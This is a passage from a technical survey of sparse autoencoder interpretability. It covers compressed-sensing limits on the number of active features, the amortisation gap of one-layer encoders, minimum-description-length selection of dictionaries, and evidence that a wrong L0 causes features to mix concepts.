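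$$d \;\ge\; C\,k \log(m/k)$$

for some constant $C$. Under the coherence guarantee, $d$ has to grow roughly as $4k^2$.

One way to derive this result uses the *restricted isometry property*, which requires every set of $2k$ directions to be nearly orthogonal. In the version that Bruckstein and colleagues quote, the length of any combination of $2k$ directions must be within 41% of the length of its coefficient vector. Basis pursuit then recovers every code with $k$ active directions. Random dictionaries have this property with high probability when $d$ satisfies the scaling above, but any two features with a cosine above 0.65 violate it. Learned dictionaries that split one concept into several similar features could easily contain such a pair.

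The scaling alone does not give a number, because $C$ is unspecified. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, worked out the constants for basis pursuit with random Gaussian dictionaries. When $m$ is much larger than $d$, the limits are approximately

$$k_{\text{typical}} \approx \frac{d}{2\ln(m/d)}, \qquad k_{\text{all}} \approx \frac{d}{2e\,\ln\!\bigl(m/(d\sqrt{\pi})\bigr)}.$$

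The first limit is a *phase transition*. In large problems, basis pursuit recovers almost every code with $k$ slightly below it and fails on a substantial share of codes with $k$ slightly above it. Below the second limit, basis pursuit recovers every code. The leading constants are the same when activations cannot be negative, as in most SAEs.

For 768 dimensions and 25,000 features, the formulas give limits of about 110 active features for typical codes and 48 for all codes. The limit of 48 is somewhat too high because its formula approaches the true threshold slowly from above.

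| Result, for $d = 768$ and $m = 25{,}000$ | Largest $k$ | Codes covered | Dictionary | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | 384 | All | Known, with the highest possible spark | The code is unique |
| Coherence | 14 | All | Known, at the Welch bound | Both fast methods find the code |
| Donoho and Tanner, all codes | Under 48 | All | Known, random | Basis pursuit finds the code |
| Donoho and Tanner, typical codes | About 110 | Nearly all | Known, random | Basis pursuit finds the code |

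The GPT-2 dictionary's L0 of 65 is above the limit for recovering all codes but well below the limit for typical ones. If the assumptions held, most codes with 65 active features would be recoverable, though there might be exceptions. Exceeding the first limit does not prove that recovery fails for some codes, because Donoho and Tanner's formula gives only a sufficient condition. *Living on the edge* (2013) lists as an open question whether a sharp threshold exists for all codes.

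It is less clear how far the assumptions hold. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, ran millions of linear programs with many kinds of non-Gaussian random matrices and found transitions in the same places, apart from small deviations that shrank with problem size. This makes the Gaussian assumption less worrying. But the typical-case limit also assumes that the active directions are a random set, chosen independently of the geometry. In language, related concepts tend to occur together. A text about Warsaw is likely to activate concepts for Poland, capitals and Europe, and a network may well store these in similar directions, which would make them harder to separate. Training could also push the directions of concepts that often occur together further apart, which would make recovery easier than in the random case, so the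 figure of 110 could be too high or too low.

The typical-case limit falls as the dictionary gets wider, because there are more wrong directions to rule out. In 768 dimensions, it is about 102 active features for a width of 32,768 and 38 for 16.8 million. The bit counts for these two widths also favoured a small $k$ in a wide dictionary, but for a different reason.

### Recovering the dictionary itself

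An SAE has to learn the dictionary from the same vectors it encodes. Some ambiguity is unavoidable, since we can list the directions in any order, or double the length of one and halve its activations. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, studied when the dictionary is unique apart from such changes. One condition is again that $k$ is below half the spark, and the other is that the data include several examples for each possible set of active directions.

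The reason for the second condition is geometric. All vectors that use the same $k$ directions lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. If more than $k$ vectors lie in such a subspace, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so we can identify the subspace. Where two subspaces share only a line, that line is one of the directions. But with 65 active features out of 25,000, there are about $10^{195}$ possible sets, and no dataset could contain examples of them all. The theorem shows that sparse data can determine a dictionary in principle, but we can infer little from it about whether a billion tokens would be enough.

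Typical-case results require weaker assumptions about the data. In *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*, Schnass analysed the objective of K-SVD, a popular algorithm that alternates between finding sparse codes and updating the dictionary. If the true directions cover the space evenly and the coefficients are random with symmetric signs, the true dictionary is a local minimum of that objective. Training that starts close enough should therefore reach it, but training from a random start could stop at a different minimum. SAE activations are also usually non-negative, so the assumption of symmetric signs does not apply to them directly.

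### What a one-layer encoder misses

Matching pursuit and basis pursuit solve a new problem for every vector. An SAE learns one encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function, and applies it to every vector. Researchers call this *amortised* inference, because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved that such an encoder cannot recover every code exactly, even when recovery is possible according to compressed sensing theory. They call the shortfall the *amortisation gap*.

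The proof needs only codes with one or two active concepts:

1. Before the nonlinear step, the encoder's output is a linear function of the code. When two concepts are active together, the output for each is therefore the sum of what the two produce separately.
2. Each concept must have the correct activation both when it is alone and when any other concept joins it. So no concept may contribute anything to another concept's output.
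3. The matrix that maps true codes to encoder outputs must then be diagonal, with a rank equal to the number of concepts.
4. But the code has passed through a vector with fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so the rank cannot be that high. This is a contradiction.

The encoder could read each concept along a direction at right angles to all the others if there were no more concepts than dimensions, but no such directions exist when there are more. The argument also applies to TopK and JumpReLU, since both pass the values of active features through unchanged. It shows that a gap exists but not how large it is. An encoder could still identify the right features while getting their strengths slightly wrong.

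To measure the gap, O'Neill and Klindt generated data with 16 concepts, 8 dimensions and 3 active concepts per example. With twice as many concepts as dimensions, basis pursuit can typically recover up to about $0.385d$ active concepts, or 3.1 here, so the task is close to the limit. They scored each method by the average correlation between true and recovered activations.

When encoders were trained directly on the true codes, one with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. When only the true dictionary was supplied, a hidden layer again improved results by nearly 10%, and optimising the code separately for each vector did best. In the realistic case, where the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, sparse coding with per-vector optimisation beat the others by more than 10% on the codes. Sparse coding and the encoders with a hidden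 layer both recovered the dictionary about 10% better than the SAE.

With other numbers of concepts and dimensions, sparse coding beat the SAE in almost every case. Its lead was largest where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. These tests used independent concepts and SAEs with an L1 penalty, whose shrinkage may explain part of the gap. O'Neill and Klindt did not test TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

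They also trained two dictionaries of 16,896 features on GPT-2 Small's activations. The SAE had an error of 6.2% at an L0 of 39.6, and the version with a hidden layer in the encoder had an error of 5.1% at an L0 of 40.2. The frontier therefore depends on the encoder as well as the data. Some of the improvement may come from more usable features, because 71% of the SAE's features had stopped activating, compared with 66% of the other dictionary's. GPT-4's explanations of 200 features from each dictionary predicted activations about equally well.

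O'Neill and Klindt disagree with the common objection that stronger encoders might find structure the network itself never uses. They consider it overly conservative, because a transformer also processes its activations through many layers. Stronger encoders pose a more practical problem for replacement models, where the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another is a simple product only because the later feature reads its input linearly. A hidden layer or an optimisation procedure in the encoder would make that effect depend on the other active features, and the edges of an attribution graph would be harder to interpret. In circuit research, the amortisation gap is partly a result of keeping these edges simple.

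Shi and colleagues describe a related result for purely linear readouts. To read back every combination of $k$ active concepts, a single linear map needs a dimension that grows almost as $k^2$, whereas sparse optimisation needs only about $k$ times a logarithm. An SAE's encoder adds a threshold to a linear map, so it falls between the two, and its practical limit may be well below the 110 active features that basis pursuit could handle.

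### Codes that leave some error

The uniqueness theorems require the code to reproduce the vector exactly, which no dictionary for a language model does. An arbitrary vector in 768 dimensions generally needs 768 active directions for a perfect fit. Bruckstein and colleagues therefore also consider a relaxed problem, which asks for the sparsest code whose error has a length of at most $\delta$. If the true code $a$ meets that tolerance and the coherence condition, any solution $\hat{a}$ satisfies

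$$\|\hat{a} - a\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4\delta^2}{1 - \mu(2k-1)}.$$

At the Welch bound, with 14 active features, the right-hand side is 98 times the squared error. If the FVU is 10%, the recovered code can be wrong by almost ten times the squared length of the vector, so the guarantee is useless.

Identifying the active features is harder still. Even when only one feature is active, the theorem for matching pursuit requires its activation to be more than twice as large as the whole remaining error. In a code with 65 nearly orthogonal active features and an FVU of 10%, an average activation is only about 0.37 times as large as that error. This is far below the requirement, and the weakest active features fall even further short. They may still be correctly identified, but these worst-case theorems don't guarantee it.

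The tolerance $\delta$ also brings back the problem of choosing an operating point. In the exact case, the data determine the best L0. Basis pursuit does not take $k$ as an input, and if the conditions hold, it finds as many active directions as the true code has, whether that is 9 or 90. Once some error is allowed, $k$ depends on $\delta$, which should equal the size of the part of the vector that has no sparse structure. An engineer who has measured a sensor's noise knows that size, but nobody knows it for a language model's activations. The fitted floor in Gao and colleagues' scaling formula is at best a rough estimate of it.

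The classical bounds can rule out some values of L0 but cannot select one. For a random dictionary with the dimensions of the GPT-2 example, they give reason to distrust codes with many more than 110 active features, and the ceiling is probably lower for a one-layer encoder. Below that ceiling, the theorems cannot be used to choose between 20 active features and 60, because the choice depends on how many concepts are really active in each vector, which the theorems take as given.

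## Choosing the shortest description

Many dictionaries can meet a fixed error tolerance, because a wider one can usually reach the same error with fewer active features. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing the dictionary that needs the fewest bits. The idea comes from the *minimum description length* principle (MDL), a statistical version of Occam's razor. MDL selects the model that allows the shortest message among those that fit the data well enough. An *MDL-SAE* is a sparse autoencoder chosen in this way.

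### The rule and its procedure

The message consists of the decoder, which the sender transmits once, and the active features of every token. The decoder's cost does not grow with the dataset, so Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out. For a dictionary of width $D$ with $B$ bits per value, they bound the rest by

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

Doubling the dictionary's width adds one bit per active feature. With 65 of 25,000 features active and 7 bits per value, doubling shortens the description only if L0 falls below about 62 at the same error.

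The full procedure has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable loss. This can be the reconstruction error, or the model's prediction loss when the reconstructions replace its activations.
2. Train a set of SAEs with different widths and sparsities that all meet the tolerance.
3. Round the activations more and more coarsely until the loss exceeds the tolerance. This gives the number of bits that each value needs.
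4. Compute the entropy of each feature's rounded activations, and add up the entropies.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

The entropies in step 4 give a tighter count than the bound because they reflect how often each feature fires. A feature that never fires adds no bits. If the 25,000 features in the example all fired equally often, the total would be about 1,107 bits, compared with 1,405 from the bound.

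A short message can still be unreadable, as any compressed computer file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require *independent additivity*, which means that the explanation of several active features is roughly the sum of their separate explanations:

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Their argument rests on the limits of human memory. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, and nobody could learn how each pair interacts. A linear decoder meets the requirement because each feature adds its own vector regardless of the others. A nonlinear decoder might compress further, but a reader could no longer interpret one feature without checking the rest. A lookup table also meets the requirement, because only one feature is active at a time and it has nothing to interact with, so only the bit count can rule it out.

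### The GPT-2 comparison

To show that the bit count does rule out extremes, Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three codes for GPT-2 Small, all with 7 bits per value:

| Code | Bits per token, as printed | Bits per token, from the bound |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| The 768 activations themselves | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible text of 128 tokens | 13,993 | 2,006 |

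The last row contains a mistake. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, naming one text takes 1,999 bits. The bound adds 7 bits for the value, but the printed figure is 1,999 multiplied by 7. After the correction, the SAE still has the shortest code, but the lookup table's code is 1.4 times as long instead of ten times. The lookup table's code also becomes shorter than the code for the dense activations.

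The comparison with dense activations is also weaker than it looks, because the SAE leaves 7% of the variance unexplained while the other two codes are essentially lossless. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this is slightly unfair, but it has a large effect on description length. Shannon's Gaussian formula gives about 1,473 bits for 768 components of equal variance at an error of 7%, and fewer if the variances are unequal. So at equal error, the SAE may have little or no advantage over a good dense code.

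Leaving out the decoder also favors the lookup table. A dataset of a billion tokens contains at most a billion different activation vectors, and naming one of them takes only 30 bits. A table built from that dataset would need 37 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE. But it would fail on new text, and its decoder would need 5,376 bits for each row, with only one token using that row. For a fixed dictionary of 25,000 features, the decoder adds only about 0.13 bits per token over the same dataset, so leaving it out barely changes the total. The omission becomes a problem when the candidates include dictionaries that grow with the data.

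For a large language model, the minimum may lie beyond any width that researchers have trained. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 gives a rough test. If a dictionary has 16.8 million features, about the widest they trained, and 16 are active, doubling its width shortens the message as long as L0 can fall to 15.5 or lower at the same error. The formula predicts an L0 of about 13.7. The bit count is still falling at that width, so the rule would recommend a wider dictionary if it left out the bits needed to describe the decoder.

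### Handwritten digits and the entropy bounce

Ayonrinde and colleagues ran the whole procedure on MNIST, a standard dataset of small handwritten-digit images. They trained BatchTopK SAEs to a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. About 5 bits per value were enough, since rounding to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001, roughly as much as it varied between trained SAEs.

The description was shortest at an intermediate sparsity. Narrow SAEs with many active features used most of their bits to encode feature values, and their features were small fragments of digits or dense patterns like principal components. Wide SAEs with few active features used more bits to identify which features were active, and many of their features looked like whole digits from the dataset. At the sparsity with the shortest description, the features looked like pen strokes that several digits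 could share.

Strokes are a sensible way to break digits into parts, so the result is encouraging. But it comes from one small image dataset at one tolerance, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by eye. They also noticed that the bit count began to rise at about the width where dead features, which never activate, started to appear. If this held more widely, researchers could easily find the width with the lowest bit count by counting dead features, but Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test it systematically.

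Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) presents an earlier version of the idea and suggests defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". The researchers generated sparse vectors from a known number of concepts and randomly projected them into 32 dimensions. They then learned dictionaries of various widths and measured the total information in the codes and the dictionary. When they plotted this total against the reconstruction error, the dictionaries whose width matched the true number of concepts formed the frontier. These dictionaries also recovered the true directions best.

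The Anthropic researchers wrote that similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence that "real features" exist. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a similar bounce on MNIST, but it is weaker evidence because nobody knows how many concepts handwritten digits contain. A minimum can also appear simply because one part of the description length rises with width while another falls. It would be evidence of real features only if it stayed at about the same width when the tolerance or the coding scheme changed.

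### When splitting a feature saves bits

*Feature splitting* happens when a wider dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Some splits reveal a useful distinction, while others are wasteful, such as dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts. Minimising L0 encourages both kinds, but Ayonrinde and colleagues use a toy example to show that minimising bits does not.

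Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one feature for each concept and activate both when both concepts are present. Or it can have three features that never activate together: "A only", "B only" and "A and B". The two dictionaries reconstruct the data equally well.

| How often A and B occur together | Dictionary | L0 | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
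| 1% (independent) | Two features | 0.20 | 0.938 bits |
| 1% (independent) | Three features | 0.19 | 0.954 bits |
| 9% | Two features | 0.20 | 0.938 bits |
| 9% | Three features | 0.11 | 0.598 bits |

Splitting lowers L0 in both cases, but it saves bits only when the concepts occur together in more than about 2.5% of inputs, which is two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

This result depends on encoding every feature separately. The two dictionaries carry the same information, because knowing which features are active in the two-feature dictionary is enough to work out which are active in the three-feature one, and vice versa. A code that described all the features jointly would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, 0.938 in the independent case and 0.595 in the other. The rule against wasteful splitting therefore comes from independent additivity, not from compression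 itself.

Hierarchical concepts show the same dependence. Suppose that 20% of inputs involve an animal and half of those involve a bird. An ordinary SAE can learn "bird" and "other animal", which never activate together. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a *hierarchical code* instead, which sends "animal" first and "bird" only if "animal" is active. They argue that this still satisfies independent additivity, because a reader can understand each small tree of features on its own. With this code, L0 rises from 0.20 to 0.30, but the description length falls from 0.938 bits to 0.922.

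If we encode "animal" and "bird" separately, however, the same two features take 1.191 bits. This makes them worse than "bird" and "other animal", even though the dictionary has not changed. A researcher comparing dictionaries by description length therefore has to decide first which relations between features the code may use.

Description length can also break ties between codes with the same L0. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* considers a dictionary in which one feature's direction is a combination of two others, $f_3 = f_2 - \alpha f_1$. The vector $f_1 + f_2$ can also be written as $(1+\alpha)f_1 + f_3$, with the same L0 and the same error. The post gives an approximate example from an SAE for Gemma 2. The automatic labels for one pair of features were about symbols, and those for the other pair were about expressing inability. Since $\alpha$ was only 0.01, $f_2$ and $f_3$ should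 point in almost the same direction, so the example may be better evidence of unreliable labels than of ambiguous codes. The post recommends the code whose activation values are more typical of its features, because typical values take fewer bits to encode, but notes that this may not be the only solution.

### Tolerance, precision and crossing curves

The method gives a reason for choosing one width and L0 among all those that reach a given error, and Ayonrinde and colleagues present it as more principled than balancing L0 against error. But the researcher still has to choose the error, and that choice sets the trade-off between bits and accuracy, just as the weight on each bit does in rate-distortion theory.

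One way to justify a tolerance is to measure how much error a task can tolerate. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this for the vision model DINOv3 by rounding its activations and passing the results to linear readouts. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse until the activations had lost about 20% of their variance. Depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only if the loss stayed below about 10%. A tolerance chosen this way has a clear meaning, but it differs between tasks, and researchers often study a language model without a particular task in mind.

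The precision of the stored values can also change which dictionary has the shorter description. Suppose two dictionaries have the same error, but one uses 32 features out of 32,768 and the other uses 26 out of about a million. By the bound, at 5 bits per value, the narrower dictionary needs 640 bits and the wider one needs 650. At 8 bits per value, the narrower one needs 736 bits and the wider one only 728. Step 3 of the procedure partly limits the choice of precision by measuring how much the tolerance requires. But Ayonrinde and colleagues use the same precision for every feature, although some features may need only an on-off signal and others a fine scale.

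In an online discussion of the proposal, a reader asked whether the rate-distortion curves of two SAEs can cross, so that one has lower error with few bits and the other with many. The team replied that they expected crossings when all values have the same precision, but had not tested this rigorously. If the curves do cross, which SAE is better depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. The reader suggested that one SAE could then be used for a coarse description and another for detail. The team leaned towards a single SAE, perhaps with a hierarchical code that people could read at several levels.

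The curves don't always cross, though. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, a dictionary of 16.8 million features gives less error than one of 32,768 at any practical number of bits, so the choice between them doesn't depend on the tolerance.

The definition of the message varies between studies too. Unlike Mencattini and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers count the dictionary as part of it. Fel and colleagues do so as well, and add the *residual*, the part of each activation vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct:

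$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \tfrac{1}{N}L(\text{dictionary})$$

The terms are the bits for naming the $k$ active units out of $G$, for their values $z$, for the residual $r$, and for the dictionary, divided among $N$ tokens. Sending the residual brings every dictionary to the same final error $\delta$, so there is no need to train them all to the same tolerance. But the residual's bits explain nothing, so a dictionary could achieve a low total while leaving much of the message unreadable.

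### Later uses

Fel and colleagues applied their version to *block-sparse* dictionaries. A block is a small group of directions that switch on together, so one name can cover a concept that varies, such as a curve that can have any orientation. Naming 16 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits. If each block has four directions, naming the same 64 directions individually out of 16,384 takes about 600 bits.

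Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3's activations. In the version that keeps the directions within each block at right angles, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. In another version, the best size was between one and three. Description length changed little near these best sizes, so they trust only the general direction of the effect, not any exact block size.

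*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) found a more stable answer for networks that model driving scenes. Blocks of four directions gave the shortest description at error levels of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%. They also did so in all 216 comparisons that varied details such as the number of bits needed to store the dictionary and the number of tokens sharing it. The dependence on tolerance and coding scheme is therefore not always a problem in practice. But both studies used description length only to choose the size of a block, not the number of active blocks.

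There is much less evidence for language models. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculated their GPT-2 comparison from a published SAE and did not run the five steps on a language model. A full test would fix a tolerance, train SAEs of many widths on a language model's activations, and check whether the shortest description falls at a stable and useful L0. No such test seems to have appeared. The principle has spread in theoretical work. For example, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a general mathematical framework for explanations.

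Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, study splitting in language models through geometry instead of bit counts. In Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring, which no single direction can represent. Suppose that a concept fills $d$ dimensions and that at most $k$ features can be active for it, with $k$ smaller than $d$. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of features needed to reach an error of length $\varepsilon$ then grows at least as fast as

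$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

When one active feature represents a three-dimensional concept, halving the error quadruples this lower bound, but with three active features, three directions are enough however small the error. Some splitting therefore results directly from setting L0 too low for the concepts in the data.

They also prove that an L1 penalty can favor extra directions even when the dictionary can already reconstruct the concept exactly, because the extra directions reduce the loss from shrinkage. This proof does not cover TopK. Like Fel and colleagues, they address the problem by letting groups of directions activate together. On GPT-2, this made reconstruction worse but reduced *absorption*, in which a specific feature activates instead of a more general one in some cases that the general one should cover.

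## What happens when the number of active features is wrong

Description length can rank dictionaries that have about the same error, but it can't be used to choose an L0 for a dictionary of fixed width, because the error changes with L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) raise this objection and argue that L0 has a correct value, equal to the average number of concepts present in each input, and that an SAE trained at any other value learns polysemantic features. Their evidence comes from synthetic data, where they chose the concepts, and from SAEs for two small language models.

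### Five concepts and a slightly low L0

The smallest experiment has five concepts in 20 dimensions, all at right angles to one another. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two concepts on average, and this average is the *true L0*. One concept, $c_0$, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. An input is the sum of the concepts present, each with a random strength. A BatchTopK SAE with five features and an L0 of 2 learned the five concepts perfectly.

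Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained an SAE at an L0 of 1.8, which can be fractional because BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. They started it from the correct solution to rule out a bad initialization as the cause of any errors. The features for the other four concepts each gained a positive component of $c_0$, but no component of one another. When the researchers reversed the correlation, so that $c_0$ tended to be absent when the others were present, the same features gained a negative component of $c_0$. With no correlation, the features did not mix. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the features bore almost no resemblance to the concepts.

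Negative components could be common in language, where most pairs of concepts have little to do with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature for French poetry that has a negative Harry Potter component.

They treat this mixing as a form of *hedging*, a term from *Feature Hedging* (2025), which describes the same behaviour in SAEs with too few features in total. In one test, a single feature had to cover a general concept and a more specific one that occurs only with it. The error was lowest when the feature pointed between the general concept and the sum of the two, because reconstructing both imperfectly produced less error than reconstructing one perfectly.

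### Why mixing lowers the error

In the earlier example, two active features rebuilt the output $(6, 3, 2, 1)$ as $(6, 3, 0, 0)$. Suppose each axis is a concept, and we tilt the second feature slightly so that it points along $(0, 1, \varepsilon, 0)$. Whenever it is active, it now also writes a little of the third concept. This reduces the error if the third concept is present but its own feature was not selected, and increases the error if the third concept is absent.

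| Tilt $\varepsilon$ | Squared error if the third concept is present but cut off | Squared error if it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 3.88 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.80 |

The errors cover only the second and third axes. A small tilt $\varepsilon$ reduces error in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and increases it in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A tilt of 0.01 lowers the average error if the third concept is present and cut off on more than about 0.7% of the inputs where the second feature is active. For a smaller tilt, this threshold is even lower.

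Chanin and Garriga-Alonso turn this into two theorems. Both assume that the concepts are at right angles and that the encoder and decoder share their weights and have no biases. The first theorem concerns two concepts and an SAE with two features, only one of which can be active at a time. If the concepts ever occur together, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes them. In their example, the first concept occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. With all strengths equal to 1, features that each match one concept give an expected squared error of 0.4. Pointing the first feature along $0.6c_1 + 0.4c_2$ reduces this to 0.154. Keeping the first feature along $c_1$ and pointing the second along $c_1 + c_2$ reduces it to zero, even though the SAE then has no feature for the second concept alone.

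The second theorem covers any number of concepts and any fixed $k$. Suppose there is some probability $P$ that feature $i$ is active while concept $j$ is present but its own feature misses the cut. Tilting feature $i$ towards concept $j$ then changes the expected error at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j],$$

where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two concepts on those inputs. The rate is negative, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, and gradient training moves away from it. Since strengths are positive, the formula always favours a positive tilt and does not explain the negative components in the toy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the proof requires only that the two concepts sometimes occur together, not that they are correlated, although uncorrelated concepts did not mix in their toy.

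The second theorem applies whenever any input has more than $k$ concepts, which can happen even when $k$ is not below the true average. If the five concepts in the toy were independent, 32% of inputs would contain more than two, so a TopK SAE would still be under pressure to mix concepts at $k = 2$, the true average. Only $k = 5$ would remove that pressure. Some tokens in language probably always have unusually many concepts, so the theorem suggests that the pressure on a TopK dictionary fades gradually as $k$ grows and does not stop at the true average. BatchTopK largely avoids the problem by using more features on some inputs than on others.

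### Fifty concepts and the frontier

A larger toy model has 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between concepts and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on it at L0 values of 5, 11 and 18. At 11, the SAE learned all the concepts. At 5, every feature mixed concepts, and the features for the most common concepts were the worst affected. At 18, some features mixed concepts, but many were still correct.

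The difference arises because too low an L0 always leaves some error that mixing can reduce. With an L0 of 18, the correct dictionary already reproduces every input, with its spare features at zero, so mixing cannot reduce the error further. But dictionaries that mix concepts can now do equally well, so too high an L0 allows mixing without favouring it. For example, features along $c_1 - 0.5c_2$ and $c_2 - 0.5c_1$ can rebuild $c_1$ exactly if both can be active at once.

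The researchers also compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with the true dictionary, limited to the same number of active features. On 100,000 new samples, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the true dictionary had 4.88. The true dictionary would therefore look much worse on a plot of error against L0. This is consistent with rate-distortion theory, because the mixed features are a better code when only five may be active. But researchers often use such plots to compare training methods, as Bussmann and colleagues did with BatchTopK and TopK. Below the true L0, a method could score better in such a comparison by mixing concepts more effectively.

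In another experiment on the same data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 steadily to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and held it there for the last 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features. One that started at 2 still had many incorrect features, apparently because it had settled into a local minimum. When the right L0 is uncertain, it is therefore safer to start too high and decrease it during training.

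### Detecting a wrong L0 from the decoder

Nobody knows the concepts in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many features contain a piece of the same concept, their decoder vectors should resemble one another. The proposed measure is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder vectors in a dictionary of width $m$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\cos(d_i, d_j)\bigr|$$

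If two otherwise perpendicular features of length 1 contain components $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a shared concept, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of zero. If both components are 0.2, the cosine is 0.04. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017, so mixing with components of 0.2 should be visible if it affects most of the dictionary.

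In the toy model with 50 concepts, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed at roughly the same L0 when the researchers squeezed the concepts into 40 dimensions so that they overlapped. The minimum also appeared with JumpReLU, where a wide range of sparsity coefficients led to an L0 near 11 without any target L0. This makes sense in a toy model, because representing each concept removes a substantial amount of error and there is nothing weaker left to represent. In language model activations, contributions seem to shrink gradually, so there may be no similar range of coefficients that leads to the same L0.

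The measure misses some kinds of mixing. Features along $c_1 + c_2$ and $c_1 - c_2$ both combine two concepts, but they add nothing to $c_{\text{dec}}$ because they are at right angles. The measure can also be high without mixing. If a network stores related concepts in similar directions, a correct dictionary will have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than one that replaces them with unrelated features.

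### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features at a range of L0 values on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with scores on more than 100 *sparse probing* tasks, which measure how well a simple classifier can detect a property of the text from a few features. For Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. For Gemma, it dropped steeply as L0 rose and then stayed almost flat over a wide range. In both models, the steep part ended near an L0 of 200, and probing scores peaked at about the same point.

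On layer 12 of Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between about 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. The researchers put the correct L0 for this layer at 200 to 250. They also found that most SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAE features, had an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in common use are too sparse.

The agreement with sparse probing is the best evidence for this conclusion, since the probing tasks do not depend on decoder geometry. But the effect is modest, as the probing score on layer 12 varied by less than 0.1 across L0 values from very low to about 3,000. The criterion also changed from the minimum of $c_{\text{dec}}$, which matched the true L0 in the toy models, to the bend in the curve just above the steep part, which was the best match in the language models. These two points were in different places for Gemma's layer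 5. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the measure is better at ruling out values that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum.

Sparse probing also may not penalize a high L0 enough. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested several benchmarks on synthetic data and found that the most reliable was a version of sparse probing that uses many datasets. Its scores mainly follow how well the decoder vectors match the true concepts, and that match stays good at high L0. For most training methods, a second measure of whether each feature is active on the right inputs gets worse once L0 passes a clear optimum. A probe can learn a threshold that filters out the extra activations, but a person reading the list of active features cannot. The L0 with the best probing score could therefore be higher than the L0 that makes features easiest to trust.

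In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a little more support for a higher L0. They had a language model write texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked how often the feature was active on the new texts. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with L0 values from 20 to 200, this rate rose slightly with L0.

### Agreement between training runs

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) propose choosing $k$ by training several SAEs from different random starts and checking whether they learn the same features. They match the features of two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total absolute cosine, and report the average cosine. A score of 1 means the two runs found the same directions. They reason that a feature that appears in every run is less likely to be an accident of one run.

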